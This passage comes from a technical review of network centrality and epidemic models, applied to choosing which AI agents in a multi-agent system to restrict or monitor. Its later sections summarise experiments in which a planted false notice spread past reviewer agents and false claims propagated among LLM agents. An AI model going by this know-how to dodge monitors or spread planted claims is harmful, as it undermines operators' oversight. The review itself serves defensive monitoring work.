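| Links the community-aware measure uses | Strong communities ($\mu$ = 0.05) | Weak communities ($\mu$ = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside communities | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
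| Between communities | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Both | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

When communities are strong, about 95 per cent of links are internal, so most standard measures mainly reflect a node's position inside its own community and contain little information about which nodes connect communities. Some of the low correlation comes from tied scores, though. At $\mu$ = 0.05, a node with eight links has on average only 0.4 links to other communities, so most nodes have none, and a simple count of such links can't rank those nodes against each other.

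In networks with strong communities, betweenness was the only standard measure to correlate above 0.70 with any measure that Rajeh and colleagues class as using links between communities. That measure was bridging centrality, which multiplies betweenness by a factor based on the degrees of the node and its neighbours, so the correlation is partly due to how bridging centrality is defined.

These patterns depended little on how unequal the degrees were. The inequality of community sizes also had a limited effect, although correlations for some measures fell when there were many small communities and a few large ones.

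Rajeh and colleagues then studied 50 real networks, using software to find the communities. Most followed the same pattern. In a Facebook network with strong communities ($\mu$ = 0.077), the measures based on links between communities mostly correlated weakly with the standard ones. In a New Zealand collaboration network with weak communities ($\mu$ = 0.564), most of those correlations were high. The Caltech network was an exception, with high correlations between nearly all measures despite its weak communities ($\mu$ = 0.410).

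Across all the real networks, the mixing parameter and transitivity (the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other) had the strongest influence on the correlations. The mixing parameter therefore helps to predict disagreement, but the direction of its effect depends on the kind of measure. When communities are stronger, standard measures correlate more with measures based on links within communities and less with measures based on links between them.

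### Ranking when links run one way

The studies by Oldham and Bi and their colleagues treat all links as two-way. Among agents, instructions may flow mostly from one team to the next, and the position of the whole team can then matter more than an agent's own links. Masuda, Kawamura and Kori (2009), in *Impact of hierarchical modular structure on ranking of individual nodes*, study this with a relative of PageRank that they call influence:

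$$v_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} v_j}{k_i^{\text{in}}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link from $i$ to $j$, and $k_i^{\text{in}}$ is the total weight of the links that $i$ receives. A node scores high if it sends to influential nodes and receives little. In one model of opinion formation, where nodes keep moving towards the opinions they receive until all agree, $v_i$ is the weight of node $i$'s initial opinion in the final shared opinion. Multiplying $v_i$ by $k_i^{\text{in}}$ gives PageRank without random jumps on the graph with all links reversed.

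A quick way to estimate a node's influence is to divide the total weight of its outgoing links by that of its incoming links. This estimate can be badly wrong in a modular graph. Suppose five teams work in sequence, and each sends messages to the next with weight 1 and feedback to the previous one with weight 0.1. Agents in the second, third and fourth teams send as much as they receive, so the estimate is 1 for all of them. By Masuda and colleagues' formula, however, influence falls tenfold from each team to the next. In the opinion model, a false belief that starts with an agent in the second team would therefore have 100 times as much effect on what everyone ends up believing as one that starts with an agent in the fourth.

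Masuda and colleagues correct the estimate by multiplying it by the influence of the node's community, which they calculate on a small graph with one node per community. They tested the original and corrected estimates on a worm's neurons, an email network and a set of web pages. For the web pages, they reversed the links first, because a link to a page is a sign of that page's influence. The table gives the correlation of each estimate with actual influence.

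| Network | Nodes | Own links only, log scale | With community, log scale | Own links only, raw scores | With community, raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm neurons | 274 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Email | 9,079 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Web pages | 53,968 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On a log scale, community membership improved the estimate in all three networks. In the email network, a community's influence alone correlated at 0.81 with its members' influence, much more strongly than the members' own links did. A person's rank there depended more on their group than on how many messages they sent and received.

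The raw scores give much more weight to the few nodes at the top, and for these scores the correction helped only with the worm's neurons. Neither estimate worked for the web pages. In the email network, the correction lowered the correlation of the raw scores for PageRank from 0.40 to 0.27. Masuda and colleagues say their method works best for nodes with low scores, which an operator with a small budget would leave out anyway. Operators who know the whole graph don't need these estimates, because a computer can calculate PageRank directly for tens of thousands of agents in seconds.

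## Simulated networks with controlled community strength

Real networks differ in size, density and other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of a result is due to their communities. In a simulated network, an experimenter can change the mixing parameter $\mu$ and keep the other settings fixed. *Centrality in Modular Networks* (Ghalmane, El Hassouni and colleagues, 2018) uses this method to compare nodes' influence inside their own community with their influence on other communities.

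### Separate scores for inside and outside links

Their method works with any centrality measure. It first deletes all links between communities and calculates the measure on what is left, which gives each node an inside score. It then goes back to the full graph, deletes the links inside communities and calculates the measure again, which gives an outside score. The two scores add up to the node's ordinary score for degree but not for betweenness, because many shortest paths in the full graph use both kinds of link.

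Ghalmane and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 22 nodes in four communities. Nodes 4 and 11 have the highest degree, with seven links each. Node 11 is linked to every other member of its community and to no one outside it. Node 4 has only three links inside its community, where two other members have more, but its four outside links reach all three other communities.

To rank the nodes, an operator has to turn the two scores into one. A simple way is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 7 for node 11 and 5 for node 4. Dividing the outside score by the inside score reverses the order, with 0 for node 11 and 1.33 for node 4. Ghalmane and colleagues also propose a weighted combination:

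$$W(i) = (1-\mu_C)\,c_{\text{in}}(i) + \mu_C\,c_{\text{out}}(i), \qquad \mu_C = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} k_j^{\text{ext}}}{\sum_{j \in C} k_j}$$

Here $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the inside and outside scores, and $\mu_C$ is the share of community $C$'s links that go outside it. The inside score counts for more when few links leave the community. If nodes 4 and 11 belonged to communities with the same $\mu_C$, node 11 would rank higher below $\mu_C = 0.5$ and node 4 would rank higher above it. At 0.5, the weighted score based on degree is half the ordinary degree, so both give the same ranking.

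When the relay R is treated as its own community in the eighteen-agent example, the weighted score also ranks the agents in the same order as degree, with R last. Very few links leave the teams, so the inside score dominates.

### Which nodes spread a contagion furthest

Ghalmane and colleagues generated networks of 4,000 nodes with an average of seven links per node and communities of 15 to 200 nodes. They made five networks for each of three values of $\mu$. They started each run by infecting the top-ranked nodes. At every step, infected nodes had a 10 per cent chance of infecting a neighbour and a 10 per cent chance of recovering. Recovered nodes could not be infected again.

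The table shows how much larger or smaller the contagion was than when the starting nodes were chosen using the standard version of the same measure. The figures are approximate averages for degree, betweenness, closeness and eigenvector centrality, with exceptions in brackets.

| $\mu$ | Inside score | Outside score | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +20% (betweenness +10%) | Smaller | +42% |
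| 0.4 | +5% (degree +12%) | +12% (degree +17%) | +29% |
| 0.7 | −5% | +5% | +25% |

When communities are strong, a contagion often dies out before it leaves the community where it started, so nodes that are well connected within their own community spread it furthest. At $\mu$ = 0.4, many more links lead out of the community, and nodes with good outside connections spread the contagion further. At $\mu$ = 0.7, most links run between communities. The graph of outside links is then nearly the whole graph, so the outside score has only a small advantage over the standard measure.

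These gains are surprisingly large, at least for degree, because the software that generates the networks gives every node roughly the same share of outside links. At $\mu$ = 0.1, a node with 50 links has about 45 inside its community, and a node with 20 has about 18. Ranking nodes by inside links should therefore select nearly the same nodes as ranking them by all links. Pairs like nodes 4 and 11, which have equal degree but opposite roles, are rare in such networks.

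The paper's description of the infection rate is also ambiguous. If an infected node tries to infect every neighbour at every step, the contagion has about an even chance of crossing a given link before the node recovers. With seven links per node, it should then reach most of the network from almost any starting node, which leaves little room for a gain of 42 per cent. The wording could also mean that an infected node tries only one neighbour per step, which would make the contagion much weaker.

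Ghalmane and colleagues found the same general pattern in seven real networks. They detected the communities with Louvain, an algorithm that looks for the division with the highest modularity. The next table gives the results for betweenness when 8 per cent of the nodes were infected at the start.

| Network | $\mu$ | Inside score | Outside score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, survey participants | 0.03 | +19% | Smaller |
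| Power grid, western US | 0.03 | +14% | Smaller |
| Physics co-authors | 0.10 | +9% | Smaller |
| Facebook, Princeton | 0.35 | +8% | +12% |
| E-mail, research institution | 0.42 | +7% | +13% |
| Facebook, Caltech | 0.45 | +3% | +15% |

In the first three networks, choosing by the outside score made the contagion 4 to 11 per cent smaller. The seventh network, of Facebook users at Georgetown, has the weakest communities ($\mu$ = 0.52). Averaged over the four measures, choosing by the outside score there made the contagion about 10 per cent smaller, while choosing by the inside score made it about 5 per cent larger.

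The e-mail network is the most similar to a communication graph of AI agents. It links any two of its 986 addresses that exchanged at least one message. An operator looking for the strongest spreaders in such a network would do better with outside betweenness than ordinary betweenness. However, the links have no direction or weight, so the test ignores who wrote to whom and how often.

### A different result with other measures

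Rajeh and Cherifi (2024), in *On the role of diffusion dynamics on community-aware centrality measures*, also infected the top-ranked nodes, but their results for strong communities suggest the opposite. They compared eight community-aware measures on simulated networks and 40 real ones. In simulated networks with strong communities ($\mu$ = 0.05), one of the best measures was Comm, which favours nodes with links outside their community. Infecting the top 10 per cent of nodes by Comm produced a contagion 8.5 to 15 per cent larger than infecting the top 10 per cent by degree, depending on how the community sizes varied.

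Gupta, Singh and Cherifi designed Comm to find both hubs and bridges (*Centrality Measures for Networks with Community Structure*, 2016). It rescales the counts of links inside and outside a node's community so that the highest count of each kind in a community gets the same value, then squares the outside part. A node with a single outside link can therefore score very high if no other node in its community has more. Ghalmane and colleagues' outside score ignores inside links, which may be one reason it did badly in strong communities while Comm did well.

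At $\mu$ = 0.7, the community-aware measures did about as well as degree in Rajeh and Cherifi's simulated networks. They recommend degree for such networks because it doesn't require knowing the communities.

Which nodes did best also depended on how the contagion spread. In one of Rajeh and Cherifi's models, a node becomes active only once a large enough share of its neighbours is active. When few nodes started out active, the best starting nodes were well connected inside their communities. A bridge usually has too few links into a neighbouring community to activate any node there on its own. The same was true of the gateways in the eighteen-agent example when agents had to receive a claim from two others.

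### Tests that remove nodes

None of these simulations tests restriction, because the chosen nodes start the contagion. Ghalmane and colleagues nevertheless conclude in *Centrality in Modular Networks*, from the results at $\mu$ = 0.1, that it is more efficient to immunise influential nodes inside communities when few links run between communities. They measured how far a contagion spreads from the chosen nodes, but not how much smaller it would be if those nodes could not catch it or pass it on.

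*Community-based Immunization Strategies for Epidemic Control* (2014) comes closer to testing the same scores for restriction. It ranks nodes by inside degree and by outside degree, immunises the top-ranked ones and simulates an epidemic on networks with $\mu$ between 0.3 and 0.7. Both rankings were almost as effective as ordinary degree and betweenness, so they did not show the gains seen for spreading. However, the tests did not cover very strong communities.

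Magelinski, Bartulovic and Carley (2020), in *Measuring Node Contribution to Community Structure with Modularity Vitality*, tested the weighted combination by removing nodes. They also tried it with the weights swapped, so that outside links count for more when communities are strong. Their own measure, modularity vitality, is the change in modularity when a node disappears and all other nodes stay in their communities:

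$$V(i) = Q(G) - Q(G - i)$$

where $G$ is the full graph and $G - i$ is the graph without node $i$. If removing a node raises modularity, its vitality is negative and Magelinski and colleagues class it as a bridge. They class nodes with positive vitality as hubs.

The test scores every node on the intact network, removes nodes in order of their scores, and records the size of the largest remaining component as a fraction of the original network. The table gives the area under the curve of this fraction as nodes are removed. A smaller area is better because it means the network broke up sooner. The generated networks had 1,000 nodes in 10 to 20 dense groups. The road network covers Pennsylvania and has about 1.1 million nodes, and the Twitter network has 7.5 million accounts active around the 2019 Canadian election.

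| Ranking | Generated ($Q$ = 0.91) | Roads ($Q$ = 0.99) | Twitter ($Q$ = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity vitality, bridges first | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.430 |
| Modularity vitality, ignoring the sign | 0.211 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Weighted degree, weights swapped | 0.169 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Weighted degree | 0.381 | 0.120 | 0.023 |
| Community hub-bridge | 0.383 | 0.162 | 0.029 |
| Degree | 0.347 | 0.122 | 0.022 |

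In the generated networks, the weighted combination did worse than plain degree, and swapping its weights cut the area by more than half. A ranking that favours links within communities may find strong spreaders, but it is a poor way to break up a network with strong communities. On the roads, removing the 1.6 per cent of nodes with the most negative vitality shrank the largest component to less than 1 per cent of the original size, and the swapped weights worked almost as well.

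Removing bridges before hubs worked badly on Twitter. Some accounts there have an enormous number of links, mostly inside one community, so they count as hubs and are removed last. Ranking accounts by plain degree tied for the best result. An operator whose graph has a few agents with very many links may therefore gain nothing from a community-aware measure.

The sign of modularity vitality can also be misleading in small graphs. In the eighteen-agent example, ordinary members of team A have negative vitality although they have no links outside the team. Removing one makes the three teams more equal in size, which raises modularity. The gateways of teams B and C have positive vitality and so count as hubs, even though they connect their teams to the rest of the graph.

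### When blocking hubs works better

Community hub-bridge did worse than degree on all three networks in that table, but it had done well in an earlier test. Ghalmane, El Hassouni and Cherifi (2018), in *Immunization of networks with non-overlapping community structure*, defined it as

$$H(i) = n_C\,k_i^{\text{int}} + b_i\,k_i^{\text{ext}}$$

where $n_C$ is the size of the node's community, $k_i^{\text{int}}$ and $k_i^{\text{ext}}$ are its inside and outside links, and $b_i$ is the number of other communities it links to. They also ranked nodes by $b_i$ alone. A third measure, weighted hub-bridge, multiplies the second term by the average share of links that members keep inside the community, and the first term by the share that leaves. Bridges then count for more when communities are strong, the reverse of the weighting in *Centrality in Modular Networks*.

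Ghalmane and colleagues tested blocking by making the top-ranked nodes immune, starting an infection at a random other node and counting how many nodes caught it. In simulated networks of 15,000 nodes, ranking nodes by hub-bridge gave the smallest epidemics at $\mu$ = 0.1, the number of neighbouring communities did so at $\mu$ = 0.4, and weighted hub-bridge at 0.7 and 0.9. All three measures beat degree and betweenness, except that at $\mu$ = 0.1 the number of neighbouring communities did worse than betweenness when less than 18 per cent of the nodes were immune.

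The results on six real networks were similar. In the power grid and a network of physics co-authors, which have strong communities, epidemics were at least about 10 per cent smaller with hub-bridge than with betweenness. In the Caltech and Georgetown networks, where communities are weaker, hub-bridge lost its advantage once more than 20 per cent of the nodes were immune.

The different outcomes for hub-bridge probably depend on how easily the contagion spreads. Magelinski and colleagues measure the size of the largest component, which is the most nodes an infection could reach. In the epidemic simulations, an infection may die out inside its first community, and immunising hubs makes that more likely. The best agent to remove in the eighteen-agent example also depended on how easily errors spread.

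Links to other communities add little to a node's hub-bridge score when its own community is large. In a community of 200, a node with nine inside links and one outside link scores 1,800 from the inside links and 1 from the outside link. The weights for $\mu$ = 0.1 change these contributions to 180 and 0.9, so the weighted and unweighted versions should rank nodes almost identically at that value. This casts doubt on Ghalmane and colleagues' explanation that the unweighted version performed better because the weighted one favors bridges.

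Hub-bridge is more useful when teams are small. In the ten fully linked teams of ten in which one lead per team is linked to every other lead, each lead scores 10 × 9 + 9 × 9 = 171 and everyone else scores 90, so hub-bridge ranks the leads first, as degree does.

Gupta and colleagues tested Comm by using it to choose which nodes to immunise in simulated networks of 7,500 nodes, with $\mu$ between 0.2 and 0.5. At a low infection rate, immunising about 30 per cent of nodes by degree or betweenness stopped the epidemic, and Comm was almost as effective. Methods that sample nodes at random and look only at their surroundings needed about 50 per cent. The procedure for Comm also spreads the immune nodes over the communities in proportion to community size and recalculates the scores after each removal. An operator could do both with any measure, so the comparison does not test Comm's formula alone.

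### When software has to find the communities

The simulated networks have known communities, but in many real networks an algorithm has to find them, and different algorithms can give different results. Rajeh and Cherifi used two algorithms to divide a social network called Hamsterster. Infomap, which looks for groups of nodes where a random walker tends to stay for a long time, found 64 communities of 2 to 692 nodes. Louvain found 13 communities of 6 to 307 nodes.

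The choice of community detection algorithm changed which measures did well. When a contagion needed only one contact to spread and a small or moderate share of nodes started out infected, Comm and hub-bridge did worse with Louvain's communities than with Infomap's. This may explain part of the conflict over strong communities. Ghalmane and colleagues used Louvain and found that outside scores did badly in the Facebook network of survey participants, while Rajeh and Cherifi mainly used Infomap and found that measures favouring bridges did best there. The choice of algorithm cannot explain the conflict in simulated networks, where nobody had to detect the communities.

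Even small errors in the links can affect the ranking. In *Map Equation Centrality*, Blöcker, Nieves and Rosvall (2022) generated a network of 1,000 nodes with seven communities and $\mu$ = 0.1, then rewired some of its links at random. Their measure scores nodes by how often a random walker visits them and how busy their community is. After a little rewiring, Infomap still found nearly the right communities, but the node ranking changed more. Some of that change is legitimate, since rewiring also alters how many links a node has.

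The exact communities seem to matter less for breaking up a network. Musciotto and Miccichè (2023), in *Exploring the landscape of dismantling strategies based on the community structure*, repeatedly removed the node with the most links outside its community and detected the communities again after each removal. The algorithms involve some chance, so different runs removed different nodes. On 20 networks of film actors, the results of 30 runs still varied by less than 1 per cent of their average. The runs agreed on the first few nodes with many links and differed mainly on nodes with few.

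Musciotto and Miccichè also used e-mail data from a research institution whose 42 departments are known. The numbers below are the average size of the largest component during the removals, as a share of all nodes, so lower is again better.

| Source of the communities | Average largest component |
|---|---|
| Louvain | 0.264 |
| Leiden, an improved version of Louvain | 0.264 |
| Official departments | 0.282 |
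| Infomap | 0.306 |

The official departments did slightly worse than the roughly eight communities that Louvain and Leiden found. Even an operator who knows each agent's team might therefore do better with communities based on the messages agents exchange. The comparison slightly favors the algorithms, because they could redraw their communities after each removal. Betweenness, recalculated after every removal, did better still and needs no communities. It took five to six times as long to compute in simulated networks, which hardly matters for a few hundred agents but would for hundreds of thousands.

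In a small graph, the result can depend on which community a single agent is assigned to. In the eighteen-agent example, the relay R could be assigned to its own community or to any team with almost no effect on modularity. The table shows which agent would be removed first under each measure. Removing R is the better choice if errors always spread.

| Measure | R on its own | R in team A | R in team B |
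|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbouring communities | R | R | R |
| Community hub-bridge | Gateway A | Gateway A | Gateway A |
| Weighted hub-bridge | Gateway A | Gateway A | R |
| Modularity vitality, bridges first | Gateway A | R | Gateway A |

Weighted hub-bridge ranks R first when R belongs to team B and last when R is a community by itself. In the second case, all of R's links leave its community, so the formula gives them a weight of zero. Ordinary betweenness ranks R first without any information about the teams.

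## Spreading, blocking and early detection need different nodes

The most influential agent in a network can mean the one whose errors would spread furthest, the one whose removal would shrink outbreaks most, or the one that would reveal an outbreak soonest. The second meaning is relevant to choosing which agents to restrict, and the third to choosing which to monitor. Knowing whose errors would spread furthest can help an operator decide which agents to test most thoroughly before deployment, but it doesn't show where to intervene later. Many studies of influential nodes, including several of the simulations with controlled communities, test only how far a contagion spreads from the chosen nodes.

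### Exact results for small graphs

Holme compared these tasks on all connected graphs of three to seven nodes, nearly 1,000 in total. In the model, an infected node infects each neighbour at rate $r$, recovers at rate 1, and then cannot be infected again. The chance that it passes the infection over a given link before recovering is $r/(1+r)$. For removal and detection, the outbreak starts at a random node. Because the graphs are small, Holme could calculate the averages exactly instead of simulating outbreaks.

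The smallest graph in which each task can have a different best node has seven nodes. Node 1 joins two hubs, nodes 5 and 6. Node 5 has two other neighbours with no further links. Node 6 also has two other neighbours, but they are linked to each other. For infection rates between about 1.62 and 1.78, node 6 is the best starting point, node 5 is the best node to remove and node 1 is the best place for a monitor. The table gives the averages at a rate of 1.7, calculated from the same model. Time is in units of the mean recovery time.

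| Average | Node 1 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak size if it starts at the node | 3.958 | 3.856 | 3.965 |
| Outbreak size after removing the node | 2.272 | 2.232 | 2.236 |
| Time until the node is infected or the outbreak ends | 0.658 | 0.718 | 0.666 |

The standard centrality measures give different rankings here too. Eigenvector centrality ranks node 6 first because of its linked neighbours, closeness ranks node 1 first, and betweenness ties nodes 1 and 5. But the choice makes little difference. Using node 6 for all three tasks would be at most about 1 per cent worse than using the best node for each. The worst choice in the table, monitoring node 5, would delay detection by 9 per cent. The range of infection rates is also narrow, corresponding to a 62 to 64 per cent chance that an infected node infects a given neighbour.

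The choice matters more in a graph of six nodes and eight links, where Holme looked for the best pair of nodes for each task. Above an infection rate of 4.62 (an 82 per cent chance of transmission per link), the three best pairs have no nodes in common. If every link passed the infection on, removing the best pair for blocking would leave two separate pairs of connected nodes and a mean outbreak of 2. Removing one of the other two best pairs instead would give a mean of 2.5. Removing the third would leave four nodes in a ring, so every outbreak would infect all four.

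Averaged over all the graphs, the best nodes for the different tasks overlap most when the infection rate is low, and with one node per task the overlap is close to 1. At low rates most outbreaks die out near their source, so the best node for each task is a well-connected one where an outbreak has the best chance of surviving. As the rate rises, outbreaks reach nearly everything connected to their source, and the best node to remove is increasingly one that breaks up the graph. The overlap generally falls, although it later partly recovers between removal and detection. The best starting points and the best nodes to remove overlap the least.

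Holme found that, for sets of two or three nodes, keeping the nodes far apart mattered more than choosing central ones. If monitors are far apart, one is more likely to be near the source of an outbreak, and starting points that are far apart have more uninfected neighbours between them. The distance between the best nodes therefore grows with the infection rate for both tasks, though more for starting points. It hardly changes for removal, where the aim is only to break up the graph. In the eighteen-agent example, too, the best three monitors were in three different teams.

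Detection can be measured in several ways. *Objective measures for sentinel surveillance in network epidemiology* (Holme, 2018) compares three: the time until an outbreak is detected or dies out, the time until detection alone, and how often detection happens at all. For some infection rates, these measures rank the nodes very differently. In the seven-node graph, node 6 is the best monitor at low rates by time until detection or extinction, but node 1 is best at every rate if only detected outbreaks count. An operator who cares about errors that do harm before dying out, such as a wrong payment, should also look at how often each monitor would detect them.

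Holme found exact calculation too slow for networks of more than seven nodes. Weis, Hébert-Dufresne and Young (2025), in *Message passing for epidemiological interventions on networks with loops*, estimate outbreaks in larger networks by calculating each node's chance of infection from those of its neighbours. They still treat spreading, vaccination and surveillance as separate problems with different objectives. The standard version of their method assumes that a node's neighbours become infected independently, so it overestimates outbreaks in networks with many short loops. A fully linked team of agents has many such loops, so an operator would need the corrected version of the method or a simulation.

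### Blockers and spreaders in real networks

Radicchi and Castellano (2017), in *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks*, compared the best nodes for starting a spread (superspreaders) with the best nodes to remove to block one (superblockers) in 51 real networks of 32 to 9,875 nodes. Several earlier papers had treated the two sets as the same.

Radicchi and Castellano chose blockers with two methods that search for the smallest set of nodes whose removal leaves only small components. They built the set of spreaders by repeatedly adding the node that most increased the average outbreak size. In their contagion model, each infected node has one chance to infect each neighbour, with probability $p$. They first set $p$ to each network's critical value, above which outbreaks can reach a sizeable share of the network.

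The best blockers and the best spreaders had few nodes in common on average, although the overlap varied widely between networks. When Radicchi and Castellano started outbreaks at a set of blockers just large enough to break up the network, the outbreaks were often smaller than those started at the same number of random nodes. Ranking nodes by degree found better spreaders than either blocking method did. The results were similar at half and at twice the critical value.

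*Immunization and targeted destruction of networks using explosive percolation* (Clusella, Grassberger and colleagues, 2016) explains why a good spreader can be a poor blocker. A node in a dense core can infect many others, but if it is removed, the infection still spreads easily through the nodes around it. The relay R in the eighteen-agent example shows that a good blocker can also be a poor spreader. R is the best single agent to remove if errors always spread. But if each link has a one in three chance of passing an error on, an error that starts at R reaches no other agent 30 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for gateway A.

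The best spreaders also changed with the chance of infection. Those at half the critical value were similar to those at the critical value, but those at twice the critical value were very different. Radicchi and Castellano conclude that no method based only on the graph can reliably find the best spreaders. They say that the best blockers do not depend on the chance of infection. This follows from their definition, which considers only the components left after removal. If the aim is instead to minimize the average outbreak size, the best node to remove can also change with the infection rate. In Holme's seven-node graph, it changes from node 6 to node 5 at a rate of 1.62.

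### Changing only the communities

Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, isolated the effect of modularity on immunisation, which neither Holme nor Radicchi and Castellano did. They generated networks of 2,000 nodes in 50 communities of 40. At first, an average node had eight links inside its community and two outside, which gave a modularity $Q$ of about 0.76. They then gradually replaced outside links with inside ones. This raised $Q$ but hardly changed how unequal the degrees were, so any effect came from the communities.

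As $Q$ rose, the correlation between degree and betweenness fell quickly. In networks with strong communities, immunising a small share of nodes by betweenness led to fewer infections than immunising the same share by degree. Random-walk centrality, which counts how often random walks between other nodes pass through a node, performed best overall. It resembles betweenness but also counts longer routes. It also clearly beat degree on contact networks that Salathé and Jones derived from Facebook data for five American universities, especially when they could immunise few people.

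In the most modular networks, however, immunising bridges did little good because outbreaks rarely left the community where they started. Salathé and Jones compared two methods that examine only part of the network. In these networks, the method that looks for bridges did slightly worse than the one that immunises random contacts of random people. The second method tends to find well-connected nodes in every community.

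Gong, Tang and colleagues (2013), in *An Efficient Immunization Strategy for Community Networks*, found a similar limit. Their method, which looks for bridges with many outside links, usually beat both methods that Salathé and Jones had compared, but did worse than either when $Q$ was between 0.95 and 0.97. $Q$ cannot exceed $1 - 1/n$ with $n$ communities, so values this high require at least 20 communities. A system with a few teams of agents cannot reach them, although its errors could still stay local if agents seldom believe messages from other teams.

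Colman, Holme and colleagues (2019) ran a comparable test for monitoring in *Efficient sentinel surveillance strategies for preventing epidemics on networks*. They generated networks with five communities of 40 nodes each and placed five monitors, either on the five nodes with the highest degree overall or on the highest-degree node in each community. They counted the infections that occurred after the first monitor caught the infection, which an early warning could have prevented.

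When more than half of all links were inside communities and degrees were fairly equal, placing one monitor in each community worked better than monitoring the five highest-degree nodes. *Outbreak detection for temporal contact data* suggests this is because high-degree nodes in a modular network may be close together. When degrees were very unequal, with a standard deviation of about 18 or more, the five highest-degree nodes were better however strong the communities were. A few orchestrators with links to many agents in every team could have the same effect in a communication graph. Colman and colleagues did not test betweenness or closeness, so their results support spreading monitors over teams but don't show which measure to use when choosing the agent within each team.

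### How well epidemic models describe AI agents

An agent can check, change or ignore a message instead of simply passing it on, whereas a virus needs only contact to spread. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an epidemic model could still describe how errors spread among agents. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. In five of the six agent frameworks they tested, every agent ended up with the error, even though some of the systems had reviewers or quality checkers.

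The model estimates the chance $s_i(t)$ that agent $i$ holds the error in round $t$:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_j \big(1-p\,A_{ji}\,s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a message from an agent with the error convinces its recipient, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. Xie and colleagues fitted $p$ and $\delta$ to each arrangement of agents.

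| Arrangement | $p$ | $\delta$ | Final share with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| Layers with side links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0.82 |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.98 |

The model's curves closely follow the observed ones, but this is a fairly easy test, since two adjustable numbers can match many smoothly rising curves. The best-fitting value of $p$ also varied between arrangements by a factor of 2.5, so an operator could not measure it in one system and assume it holds in another. Still, all four values are above the critical chance in 50 of Radicchi and Castellano's 51 networks, which suggests that errors among agents can spread widely.

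The model fails in a further experiment by Xie and colleagues on two star-shaped systems. An error planted in the central agent reached every agent, but an error planted in a worker led to average infection rates of only 9.7 and 15.9 per cent. If a worker's messages convinced the central agent with the probability of 0.67 fitted to the star, the worker would succeed within three rounds 96 per cent of the time. The central agent must therefore have been much harder to convince than the workers. A graph with equal links in both directions does not represent this difference. An operator could include it by weighting each direction of a link separately, but would have to measure those weights first.

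*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) also found that false claims spread faster and further from central agents than from agents at the edge, whose false claims often stayed contained. The agents ran on Gemini-3.5-Flash and formed their own network.

The one-in-three chance used in the eighteen-agent example is less solid evidence of how readily agents accept errors. It comes from an experiment by Niu and colleagues, who told each agent how reliable its own information was and gave every false report a reliability of 0.80. Two of the six agents had information less reliable than that, and the model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so the design fixed the share of agents accepting the claim at a third. They describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following rather than an estimate of how errors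 spread on their own.

Their mathematical model shows a separate problem with using degree. If each extra link carries as much communication as the existing ones, adding links makes it easier for an error to take off. But if every agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, and all agents are equally easy to convince, the threshold at which an error starts to multiply is the same for every graph. The graph can still affect the final outcome. In simulations of 32 agents, each with a fixed amount of communication, the chance of a large outbreak at the highest susceptibility tested ranged from 16 to 28 per cent, depending on how many links each agent had. An agent with many links may therefore spread errors less than its degree suggests if it rarely uses most of them.

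Agents may also need to hear a claim from several others before they accept it. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told small language models how many of ten peers accepted a claim, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, then asked whether they accepted it too. The chance of acceptance rose steeply around a threshold number of peers. For Mistral-7B, half of the agents would accept a plausible claim with about two peers in favour, a borderline claim with about five and an implausible one with nearly ten.

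Researchers call this complex contagion, and it makes narrow bridges less important. Links between distant groups help a simple contagion spread quickly, but a complex contagion needs several links between the same groups, known as a wide bridge, as the review *Complex Contagions* (2017) explains. Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated 30 agents and found that claims reached 67 per cent of them in a clustered network but only 43 per cent in a nearly random one with the same number of links. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) adds that nodes at the edge of the network gain influence when acceptance depends on the share of neighbours in favour. A node with many links then needs more neighbours to convince it. Standard centrality measures miss this effect.

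In the eighteen-agent example, when only team A holds a claim, the relay R hears it from at most one of its three neighbours (33 per cent). If R accepts the claim, team B's gateway hears it from one of its five neighbours (20 per cent). Agents like those in the Mistral test would often pass on a plausible claim, but in R's position they would usually reject a borderline one, so removing R would add little protection against borderline claims.

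The threshold partly reflects the agents' instructions, though, which told them to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did, unless it was clearly false. Agents told to be credulous accepted claims after a single endorsement, and those told to be highly sceptical never did. An operator would have to test the deployed agents with their actual instructions to learn which kind of contagion to expect.

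The simulated agents that had agreed on a claim kept believing it even after Banerjee and Moghaddas removed the permanent believers who had started it. Restricting the source of an error may therefore achieve little once the error has spread, which makes early detection more valuable. Relying on later agents to fix mistakes is also risky. In a study of a planner, an executor and a critic described in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

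### Agents that fail together without contact

Epidemic models also assume that problems spread along links, but agents that run on the same AI model can make the same mistake at the same time without exchanging a message. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) traces this risk to how the system is specified rather than how the agents interact.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured it by running agents separately on the same forecasting questions. The errors of agents with the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for agents with different models. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between agents, $N$ agents are worth about

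$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

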